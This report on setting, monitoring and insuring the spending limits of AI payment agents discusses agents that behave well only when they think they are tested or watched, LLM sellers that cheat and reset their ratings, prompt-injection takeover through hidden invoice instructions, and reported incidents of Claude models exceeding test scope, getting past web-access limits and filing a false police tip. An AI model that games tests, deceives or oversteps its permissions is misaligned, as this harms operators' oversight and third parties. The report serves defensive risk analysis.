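In a two-round game, a larger second round helps at first because players risk less by trusting a stranger and have more to gain if the trust works out. Past a certain point it backfires. Nearly everyone then cooperates in the first round, including those who are strategically waiting to cheat in the second, so cooperation is weaker evidence of what a partner will do next. Cheating in the second round also brings a larger gain. The best split roughly doubles the stakes from one round to the next.

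Players also did better when they had chosen the split themselves. In the last ten games, payoffs were about 19% higher from fairly even splits that players chose than from similar ones that the computer picked. Andreoni and colleagues think that the choice reveals something about a partner's character. An AI agent's request for slower promotion might seem to be a similar signal, but an untrustworthy agent that understood this could make the same request.

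The doubling shouldn't be used to set an agent's limits. The game works because many people prefer to cooperate when they expect others to, and nobody knows how common that preference is among AI agents. The game's total stakes were also fixed, whereas each promotion increases the amount the invoice agent could take.

### When a good reputation becomes a temptation

The thief in the strike-or-wait rule earns nothing from honest work, but an agent that sells its services earns fees, and a better reputation brings it more business. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this case. In each round, the agent can earn a fee on the business that customers entrust to it, or steal part of that business and start again with almost no reputation. A better reputation raises both the future fees the agent would lose by stealing and the amount it could steal today.

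If reputations change slowly, which effect is stronger depends on whether the agent would gain more by stealing or by working honestly forever. The agent earns a fee of *f* per dollar entrusted to it and can steal a share θ of the money. Honest work forever is worth *f*/(1 − *d*) per dollar. A better reputation makes stealing more tempting if θ is larger than this, and gives the agent more reason to stay honest if θ is smaller.

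Gatta and colleagues use a fee of 6 cents and let the agent steal 70 cents of each dollar. With *d* = 0.95, the future fees are worth $1.20, so a good reputation keeps the agent honest. With *d* = 0.9, they are worth only 60 cents, and stealing gains the agent a net 10 cents per dollar. But starting again has a fixed cost, equal to 5% of the most business the agent could have, and stealing isn't worth that cost while the agent has few customers. By their formula, the agent stays honest until its business reaches about 45% of the maximum and then steals, even though it never set out to deceive anyone.

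The numbers are illustrative, and the pattern fails in some cases where a few transactions can change a reputation substantially. The model also assumes that agents calculate their own profit perfectly. Still, the comparison applies directly to the invoice agent, which earns no fee. If it wanted money, it would have no honest income to protect, and each promotion would only increase the temptation to misbehave.

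Misconduct is less profitable if it forfeits a stake, meaning money put up in advance. With *d* = 0.9 and a holding cost of 3% per round, the same formula implies that a stake of about 8% of the business entrusted to the agent is enough to keep it honest at every level of reputation. The stake can be much smaller than the possible theft because the agent also loses its future fees. If the agent cared only about the present round, the stake would have to be about 61% of that business.

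Staked money can't earn anything elsewhere. An honest agent bears that cost in every round, while a thief loses the stake once. If holding the stake costs more per round than 1 − *d*, a larger stake can make stealing relatively more attractive to agents with a lot of business. In the model this never turns an honest agent into a thief, but only because Gatta and colleagues assume that the holding cost stays below the fee. They also find that larger stakes lead honest agents to put less effort into their work, because extra business becomes less profitable.

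The consequences of getting caught also matter. In the simulations, stealing was generally profitable in fewer situations for agents that had to start over under a new name than for agents that kept part of their old reputation. A platform that lowers a cheat's rating but still displays a long history of completed jobs reduces the penalty for cheating.

### A simulated market of AI sellers

Models built on profit calculations can't show what AI agents do in practice. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that put AI agents in a simulated online market with ten sellers and ten buyers. Each run lasted ten rounds of trading, and there were five runs under each set of rules. Every agent used GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The sellers' instructions gave maximizing profit as their sole objective.

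A good product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, and a poor one cost $2 and sold for $3. Buyers learned a product's quality only after paying, so selling a poor product as a good one earned $6, while honestly selling a good one earned $4. Buyers rated sellers, but sellers could erase a bad rating by re-entering the market.

In each round, the researchers interviewed every seller about five ways to exploit a rating system:

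| Kind of exploitation | Share of answers choosing it |
|---|---|
| Cheating in the final round | 100% |
| Starting again to erase bad ratings | 63% |
| Cheating before buyers have any ratings to go on | 43% |
| Building a reputation cheaply in order to use it later | 23% |
| Cheating while bad ratings are still delayed | 16% |

The 100% is weaker evidence of strategic waiting than it looks, because the interview question practically supplied the answer. Sellers had to imagine that the market was about to close and that their reputations would be deleted. The dishonest option came first and included the justification that switching to poor products would maximize profit. The question about starting again was worded as if every seller had many bad reviews because of past fraud, whether or not it had committed any.

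The question about building a reputation comes closest to testing whether an agent would wait for a higher limit, but it provides the weakest evidence. It asked whether sellers would cut their prices to gain a good reputation quickly, "potentially to leverage it later." Honest shops often do this, and the sellers in this market couldn't set their prices. At most, the answers show which strategies GPT-4o will endorse when someone describes them.

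The sales records are more useful. In one set of runs, 26% of the products that sellers listed were poor ones advertised as good. In another, such products made up 13% of sales. So the sellers cheated without being told to, and they also restarted with clean ratings about 11 times per run.

This behavior doesn't show that the sellers were waiting, because they had no reason to wait. Buyers could afford everything on sale and bought it all, so no seller ever lost a customer because of a bad rating. A seller who understood this would have cheated on every sale from the first round. GPT-4o was much more honest than its incentives encouraged it to be. The sellers did turn to deception more often in their written reasoning during the last three rounds, which fits a plan to cheat near the end, but it could also be a habit learned from human writing about final rounds.

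Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim with an $8 stake. A buyer who received a poor product could challenge the claim for $1 and collect the stake if the seller had lied. A seller who was caught lost $2 on the sale instead of earning $6. Lying about a backed product pays less than the $4 from an honest sale if buyers challenge more than a quarter of such lies, since 6 − 8 × 0.25 = 4.

False sales fell from 13% to 3% of the total, and both buyers and sellers did better on average. The improvement was less reliable when the researchers added messages about financial pressure. Stakes eliminated cheating when the messages described rising platform fees, and nearly eliminated it when they described a debt crisis. When they described a price war, sellers made 8.0 false sales per run with stakes and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs.

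Oddly, even without stakes, sellers in the markets with pressure messages made only 7 to 10 false sales per run, compared with 46 in the original market. Those sellers could also talk to each other, which may have mattered more than the pressure. The experiment used an old model and five runs, and its results varied widely, so it supports the general idea of stakes better than any particular estimate of how well they work.

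### Models that might notice tests

A model that behaves well only under observation would be hard to catch with the tests operators run before raising its permissions. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before their release, says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. So an operator can't assume that an agent that passes a test would act the same way if it thought it wasn't being tested.

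A model might suspect that it is being tested and still do what it would have done anyway. Constant suspicion could even be reassuring, because a model that was just as suspicious during real work would behave as well there as it does in tests. The danger is a model that can tell tests from real work, since it could behave well only when tested.

Such a model would considerably weaken an operator's evidence. If the invoice agent rejects all 300 forged invoices in a test, the 95% upper bound on its chance of paying a forgery is normally 1%. But if it suspected a test in nine out of ten of these cases and always behaved well when it did, only the other 30 would show how it acts when it thinks the payment is real. With 30 rejections out of 30, the upper bound is 9.5%.

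An agent's first months on a small limit also look much like a test. The payments are tiny, staff check everything, and the agent's instructions may mention the promotion scheme. A company could make this period less distinctive by checking work at random at every limit and leaving promotion out of the instructions, though promotion could then no longer serve as an incentive.

Training may teach models to attend to whoever is scoring them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and observed which side it took. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

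This matters for promotion because an agent that aims to satisfy its grader will do good work as long as the grader and the operator want the same thing. For the invoice agent, the grader is in effect whoever checks the payments. If promotion means that nobody checks them any more, such an agent loses its reason to do the work well, even if it never planned to misbehave. But the experiment used versions without the safety training that released models receive, so it shows that training can create this tendency but doesn't measure how common it is in products.

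### Whether present models plan over months

The best argument that present models are not strategically waiting is that their known misbehavior has been careless. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) reports that models in recent incidents, which included hacking other companies, left a lot of evidence in their reasoning and in computer logs. Rein concludes that current AIs still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehavior from human reviewers. An agent that had waited months to act would presumably have been more careful.

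AISI reports that it accidentally set up a hacking test that was impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to break into AISI's own testing system, which set off a security alert. The model put all its effort into the immediate task and made no attempt to look trustworthy for later.

Experiments with AI merchants also suggest that future penalties have little influence on some models. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had four models write product listings in a competitive market, where they often invented features. Complaints lowered a merchant's rating, and a lower rating reduced its sales. Even when merchants were told about this link in every round, about half of the features they added were false. Losing sales by itself also had almost no effect. The merchants became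 much more honest only when software prompted them, after their rating fell, to reconsider what they had just done.

Without a stored memory of that lesson, some merchants went back to inventing features as soon as their ratings recovered. The simpler explanation is that they were reacting to the latest prompt, though on a chart this might look like a cycle of building trust and abusing it. In a separate test, a warning about the penalty made the two commercial models more honest, but they still invented more than 40% of what they added. The models were fairly small, so the results may not apply to the best current models.

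All this evidence would miss a model that was waiting successfully, because the known incidents are the ones in which a model failed to hide what it did. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

An agent could also do the same damage without a long-term plan. The invoice agent might handle each invoice in a fresh session and remember nothing from the day before. To carry out a plan to wait for months, it would have to store the plan somewhere, and the company could find it. But it could also behave well whenever a payment is small and steal whenever one is large enough, which would only require reading the amount on each invoice.

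The strike-or-wait rule doesn't apply to such an agent, because it isn't comparing this month with the next. Raising its limit more slowly won't make it misbehave earlier, and it would build a perfect record on small payments under any schedule. The company could catch it by testing it on large fake invoices, provided the agent couldn't tell they were fake.

There is no good evidence that any current model behaves this way with payments. For the invoice company, honest mistakes and outside fraud are more likely sources of loss today. But the agent's clean record on small payments doesn't rule this behavior out.

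### Honest agents that someone else takes over

An agent with no bad intentions can cause the same loss if a fraudster takes control of it, for instance through instructions hidden in an invoice. The company would see months of good work followed by a large theft, as if the agent had been waiting. Because the cause is different, different measures help.

Here the fraudster decides when to attack. Someone who has found a working trick has reason to hurry, since the vendor might fix the weakness or another criminal might use it first. In the rule's terms, this fraudster has a low *d*. A patient fraudster could still wait until the company raises the limit. If the agent keeps a memory between sessions, the fraudster could write the hidden instruction so that the agent acts only on invoices above a certain amount.

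The agent's record contains little evidence about this danger. If nobody has yet sent it a malicious invoice, 3,000 clean payments don't show how it would respond to one. Rewards, penalties and tests of the agent's motives don't help either, because the danger doesn't come from its motives.

Slow growth does help, because the company spends less time with a high limit. Suppose again that the chance of a takeover is 1% a year and that the company recovers a quarter of the money. Over 66 months, the expected loss is about $18,600 if the limit doubles monthly until it reaches the maximum and then stays there, and about $3,600 if it grows by 10% a month. Both figures are probably too low, because an agent that can pay out more is a more attractive target.

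### Weighing the remedies

Raising limits more slowly is easy to introduce, and it protects against impatient agents and outside fraudsters. It has little effect on a very patient agent and none on one that only reacts to the size of a payment. It also delays the benefits of an honest agent.

Holding an agent's limit fixed may reveal more than raising it slowly. While an agent expects a higher limit, it may be behaving well only because it is waiting. Once it believes the limit is final, a thief with no honest income has no reason to wait, and each further month reduces the value of the theft. Clean months at a limit the agent believes is permanent are therefore evidence about its intentions. The company could hold the invoice agent at $1,000 for several months, tell it that this limit is final, and reconsider later. This would stop working if companies did it routinely, because future models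 would learn from published accounts that "final" limits tend to rise.

Stakes work best when the party that puts up the money also controls the agent's behavior. The invoice agent owns nothing, so its vendor would have to provide the stake. This wouldn't deter the agent unless it cared about the vendor's money, but it would give the vendor a reason to test for bad behavior before the company discovers it. A stake covering the full $20,000 exposure would cost the vendor about $1,000 a year if its money could otherwise earn 5%. At an exposure of $500,000, it would cost $25,000 a year, which the vendor would presumably add to its price. Having a person review every large invoice would cost the company far less, since it takes about 18 hours a year.

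Inspection is another way to learn about an agent without relying on its record. Staff or software can read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, though this works only if the model keeps writing down what it is actually doing. Gatta and colleagues suggest combining reputation with technical proofs, such as hardware that certifies which software is running. Such a proof would stop a vendor from secretly swapping the model, but it wouldn't show how the model will behave with a higher limit.

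Højmark and colleagues' method could come closer. A developer could train one copy of a model to believe that its limit will soon rise and another to believe that it never will, and then compare how they handle the same payments. If only the copy that expected no increase stole, that would show the pattern of waiting for a higher limit, which would not be visible in an ordinary record. Only the model's developer could run this test, so the invoice company would have to ask its vendor for the results.

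Operators also tend to reduce checks as an agent earns trust, so an agent that waits to misbehave is less likely to be caught. Yang and colleagues simulated a market in which they assumed that misled buyers were about 4.6 times less likely to complain about the most trusted sellers than about the least trusted. They didn't measure this figure, but it is plausible that buyers complain less about trusted sellers. To compensate, they made penalties harsher for those sellers. The invoice company could similarly check a larger share of payments after each promotion, at least for the largest amounts.

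Only a ceiling, of these remedies, works whatever the agent's motives are. It limits the loss from an agent that waits for a higher limit before stealing, from one that misbehaves only on large payments, and from an honest agent under a fraudster's control, and the company doesn't have to work out which it has. The drawback is that people must continue to do some of the work. If the invoice company raised its ceiling from $10,000 to $50,000, its exposure would grow by $400,000. Even a 2% chance that the agent is waiting would then add $8,000 to the expected loss, and no number of clean payments below $10,000 would reduce that amount.

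## Spotting trouble, cutting limits and paying for losses

A ceiling limits how much an agent can lose, but the company still has to notice when something goes wrong within that limit, stop the agent, and find out who pays for the loss. Card lenders use software to monitor every account for signs of trouble. An operator can monitor an AI agent for similar signs, though there is little evidence yet on how reliable they are.

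### Five warning signs

| Warning sign | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| More actions per day than usual | Software stuck in a loop, or a thief in a hurry | A few large payments, or slow theft |
| Payments to suppliers the agent has never paid | A thief's newly added account | A changed account number for an old supplier |
| Payments just below the limit | A thief taking as much as each payment allows | Theft in ordinary amounts |
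| A changed mix of tasks | Work that the agent's track record doesn't cover | Bad decisions on familiar work |
| Reviewers rejecting more of the agent's decisions | Declining accuracy, for instance after a model update | Errors that reviewers also miss |

All five also have innocent causes, such as a busy season or a price rise that moves a regular bill closer to the limit.

Unusual speed is the easiest sign of trouble to act on automatically. Podala Narasimha describes agents that get stuck restarting a computer system over and over, and recommends a circuit breaker, which cuts an agent off when it exceeds a set rate or budget.

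Rejections by reviewers take longer to show a problem. Suppose staff check a random 60 of the invoice agent's 300 monthly payments, and an update raises its error rate from 0.1% to 2%. The first month's sample still has a 30% chance of containing no errors.

### An alarm for the invoice agent

Suppose the company has raised the agent's payment limit to $1,000 but kept the daily cap at $2,000. In an average month, six of the agent's 300 payment requests are for $900 or more. A thief who controlled the agent could reach the cap with two $1,000 payments a day, so the company might set an alarm for days with several large requests.

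If these requests arrive at random, the average number per working day is *m* = 6/21, or about 0.29. The chance of two or more on the same day is

1 − e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m*) ≈ 3.4%

Over 21 working days, that makes 0.7 false alarms a month. Other thresholds give these results:

| Large requests in a day that set off the alarm | False alarms per month | If a thief makes two $1,000 payments a day |
|---|---|---|
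| 1 | 5.2 | Alarm at the first payment |
| 2 | 0.7 | Alarm at the second payment |
| 3 | 0.07 | No alarm |

Two is the best threshold here. If the gateway holds the second payment until someone has checked both, the thief gets $1,000 instead of the $20,000 available over ten days. If we keep the earlier guesses of a 1% chance of takeover each year and a quarter of the money recovered, the alarm saves about $140 a year on average. Checking the false alarms, at ten minutes each, takes less than an hour and a half a year.

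A thief who knew the threshold could take $10,000 in ten days by making one $1,000 payment a day, or $17,800 by making two $890 payments a day. A second alarm, for four large requests in the same Monday-to-Friday week, would catch the thief making $1,000 payments within four to seven working days but miss the one making $890 payments. It would add one false alarm about every four months.

The estimates also assume that large invoices are spread evenly over the month. If they all tend to arrive in the last two working days, the daily alarm goes off falsely about 1.6 times a month.

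Almost all alarms will be false, with roughly 850 false ones for each real one if the yearly chance of takeover is 1%. The company should therefore guard against alarm fatigue here too, by occasionally setting off the alarm with a fake payment.

### Why delay matters

Even a company that builds AI models can take months to deal with an agent's mistakes. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on October 9, 2026, describes four kinds of behavior by its Claude models. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

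On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," it wrote, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the delay did little damage in this case.

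Searches of old records can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into outsiders' systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, among transcripts of tests with internet access that the first search had left out. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

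Blocking an action before it happens removes the delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This works only for behavior the software recognizes.

For an operator, a shorter delay can pay for a higher limit. The invoice agent's exposure is its daily cap times the delay, so halving the delay allows twice the cap:

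$2,000 × 10 days = $4,000 × 5 days = $20,000

If errors instead took about 57 working days to surface, as the police tip did, the exposure would be $114,000. To bring the exposure back to $20,000, the company would have to cut the cap to about $350 a day.

The delay includes reaction time. If staff need nine days to find an error and one more to stop the agent, halving only the detection time leaves a delay of 5.5 days and allows a cap of about $3,600.

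### Freezing an agent or lowering its limit

Once the company finds a problem, it can freeze the agent or lower its limit. If someone else may be controlling the agent, the company should freeze it, since a thief can steal under any limit above zero. A lower limit makes more sense if the agent has made mistakes on larger invoices but still handles small ones well. If the cause is unclear, it's safer to freeze the agent before investigating, because delaying a bill by an hour usually does little harm.

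A freeze has to cut off the agent's access, because an instruction to stop may not work. Fortune notes that an access token, the digital pass that lets an agent use an account, can stay valid for weeks after the customer approves it. The company should therefore block the agent at the gateway and cancel its tokens.

Payments under way need separate treatment:

- If the bank hasn't received the payment, the gateway should hold it.
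- If the payment has gone out, staff should record it and, if it looks wrong, ask the bank to try to recall it.
- If nobody knows whether it went out, staff should check with the bank before anyone pays the bill again.

Otherwise, the freeze itself could cause duplicate payments.

One copy's failure is usually evidence about the others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of a hacking test in nine of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organizations. Someone watching only three of the runs would have had about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong. The test ran without the usual safeguards, so the failure rate doesn't apply to an agent paying invoices, but it shows why good behavior by a few copies isn't enough evidence that the rest will behave well.

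The company should freeze every copy if the cause could lie in something they share, such as the model or its instructions. It can then release copies as it rules out that cause. If one copy failed because of a false entry in its own memory, the others can keep working once staff have checked them for the same entry and not found it.

The promotion schemes described earlier generally make a demoted agent earn back its limit, but how hard that should be depends on what went wrong. After a false alarm, the company should restore the full limit at once. After a real failure, it should fix the cause, test the agent on many cases like the one it got wrong, and raise the limit in steps. If nobody can find the cause, the limit should stay low and not rise just because time has passed.

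### What sudden cuts cost honest customers

Lenders' experience shows the harm of cutting limits too broadly. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, studied cuts during the 2008–2009 recession and the start of the pandemic in 2020, using more than five million credit records, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB highlights impact of credit card line decreases on consumers* (2022). Cuts were four times as common among customers who had recently missed a card payment, but 67% of the customers whose limits fell had not.

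CFPB's *Credit Card Line Decreases* found that after a cut, customers with prime scores or below were typically using more than 90% of their limit on the affected card. This can happen without new borrowing. If a customer owes $2,000 on a $5,000 limit and the bank cuts the limit to $2,200, the share in use rises from 40% to 91%. Credit scores usually treat heavy use of a limit as a sign of risk, so a cut by one bank can make the customer look riskier to other lenders.

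The banks had some reason to cut limits for customers who had done nothing wrong, because a recession makes default more likely for everyone. But customers lose their spare credit when they are most likely to need it. Cuts also sometimes came without warning or explanation, according to the CFPB's *New report explores the impact of credit card line decreases on consumers*.

In 2020, lenders cut credit limits less than many people expected. American Banker's *Card issuers resisted slashing credit limits during pandemic* describes their response as more of a pause in new business than a broad withdrawal of credit, possibly because they did not want to anger customers. Customers with below-prime scores were still more likely to have their limits cut, and complaints to the CFPB about cuts rose 65% in a year.

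Losing its limit doesn't harm an AI agent in this way, but it may harm the people who depend on the agent. If the invoice company froze one agent, its staff would have to pay about 14 extra bills a day, which would take roughly half an hour at two minutes each. If it froze ten agents because of a flaw in their shared model, staff would face about 143 bills a day, taking nearly five hours. Suppliers would wait longer for their money, and some might stop deliveries. Other agents could also be delayed, such as one that orders new stock only after the last order has been paid for.

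The damage would spread further if many companies used the same model and froze it on the same day. Most of a supplier's customers could then pay late at the same time, much as a cardholder can lose credit at several banks in a recession.

The company can make a freeze less disruptive by planning a partial one in advance. For example, the agent might keep paying regular bills from long-standing suppliers if the amount and bank account match earlier payments, while staff handle everything else. This would be safe when the agent's problem was one of many kinds of honest error, but the gateway should check the match rather than the agent. A backup agent built on a different model could take over some of the work if the company has already tested it.

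### Who pays for a wrong payment

An agent owns nothing, so the losses it causes fall on the user who gave the instruction, the operator, the developer, the merchant who received the money, or an insurer. The invoice company is both user and operator, so it could have to pay in either role.

The hardest cases are payments an agent had permission to make but shouldn't have, such as the nonrefundable flight for the wrong date mentioned earlier. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) describes a similar case of a badly planned family vacation in which the airline and hotel supplied exactly what the agent ordered.

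Card rules offer limited help. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card charges at $50, but the cap probably doesn't cover a purchase by an agent the cardholder authorized to spend. Cardholders can also dispute charges for goods that never arrive or differ from what they ordered, but neither happened here. Wagman concludes that existing procedures may provide a remedy in some cases, but that no rule specifies who bears the loss when the agent's judgment was at fault.

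For now, some companies avoid the problem by asking the user for approval. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, requires a person to approve every purchase. According to Wagman, its terms leave delivery and returns to merchants and preserve the usual card protections. Wagman expects users eventually to approve an instruction once instead of each payment.

The invoice company has even less protection if it pays by bank transfer. US commercial law generally treats a business transfer as the customer's own if the customer authorized it, or if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith. A payment on a forged invoice that passed through the company's gateway would normally count as the company's own. The company could try to recover the money from whoever received it or from the agent's vendor, but software contracts often cap what a vendor owes.

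Wagman suggests deciding in advance who pays, for example whoever could have prevented the loss most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it introduced chip cards, making the party that hadn't adopted the chip liable for certain losses from counterfeit cards. This gave shops and banks a reason to upgrade.

By that standard, the invoice company should pay for a duplicate payment, since its gateway could easily compare invoice numbers. The vendor should pay if it shipped an update without testing it and the agent began misreading amounts. A loss caused by a hidden instruction in an invoice is harder to assign, because the vendor could have made the model more resistant and the company could have restricted what the agent could do. They could agree on a split in their contract, perhaps backed by the vendor's stake.

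Wagman doubts that the companies writing the technical rules for agent payments will settle who pays, since each would prefer that another party did. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would help mainly with evidence. Fortune reports that it would generally require agents with limited, revocable authority from a user to keep real-time records of what they do. It wouldn't expressly require records that connect the user's instruction to the final charge across different companies. Without that link, a dispute could be impossible to settle even if each company's records were accurate.

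### What insurers offer

Ordinary business insurance may not cover an agent's mistakes. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that most cyber policies are designed for losses from a security breach, but an agent can cause a loss using access the company deliberately gave it. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell separate cover for AI risks such as false outputs and poor performance.

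A newer policy from Cowbell is aimed at agents and will be available to US businesses from January 1, 2027, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). It applies when an AI tool exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, produces inaccurate output or is manipulated, among other events. It can pay for investigating the incident, for claims by third parties, and for usage charges when an agent gets stuck in a loop. Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, links the launch to the spread of exclusions in standard policies.

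The cover for lost money is narrower than the list of events. It applies to funds that the company can't recover after manipulation, unapproved actions or a failure of controls. If a fraudster tricked the invoice agent into paying a thief, the company would probably have a claim. If the agent confused two approved suppliers with similar names and paid the wrong one $900, that would be inaccurate output, but the policy might not replace the money, so the company should ask about this before buying.

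Claims Journal reports that some insurers are discussing exclusions for costly decisions by an agent that worked as designed, which would leave this kind of mistake uncovered. They are also considering exclusions for losses that a single AI model causes at many companies at once. As with copies of one agent, a shared flaw could make all the companies' agents fail together, and an insurer that covers 1,000 companies for $20,000 each would then owe $20 million.

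Insurers do not yet appear to offer an agent's operator a lower premium for a good track record. Insurance Journal's account of the Cowbell policy mentions no such discount, and Claims Journal reports that insurers have too little claims history to price these risks easily. That may change as more agents handle money. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports the insurance broker Lockton's warning that transactions without human involvement could change how insurers assess and price risk.

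An insurer would also learn little about rare, large losses from a clean record. A company with a 1% yearly chance of a takeover has a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and a company with twice the risk still has an 82% chance. An insurer could learn more by pooling many companies' records, but before selling a policy it can check the company's daily cap and how quickly its staff find errors. If the invoice company found errors in five days instead of ten and kept its daily cap at $2,000, the most an insurer could have to pay for stolen funds would fall from $20,000 to $10,000. That reduction is a better reason for a discount than a year without a claim.
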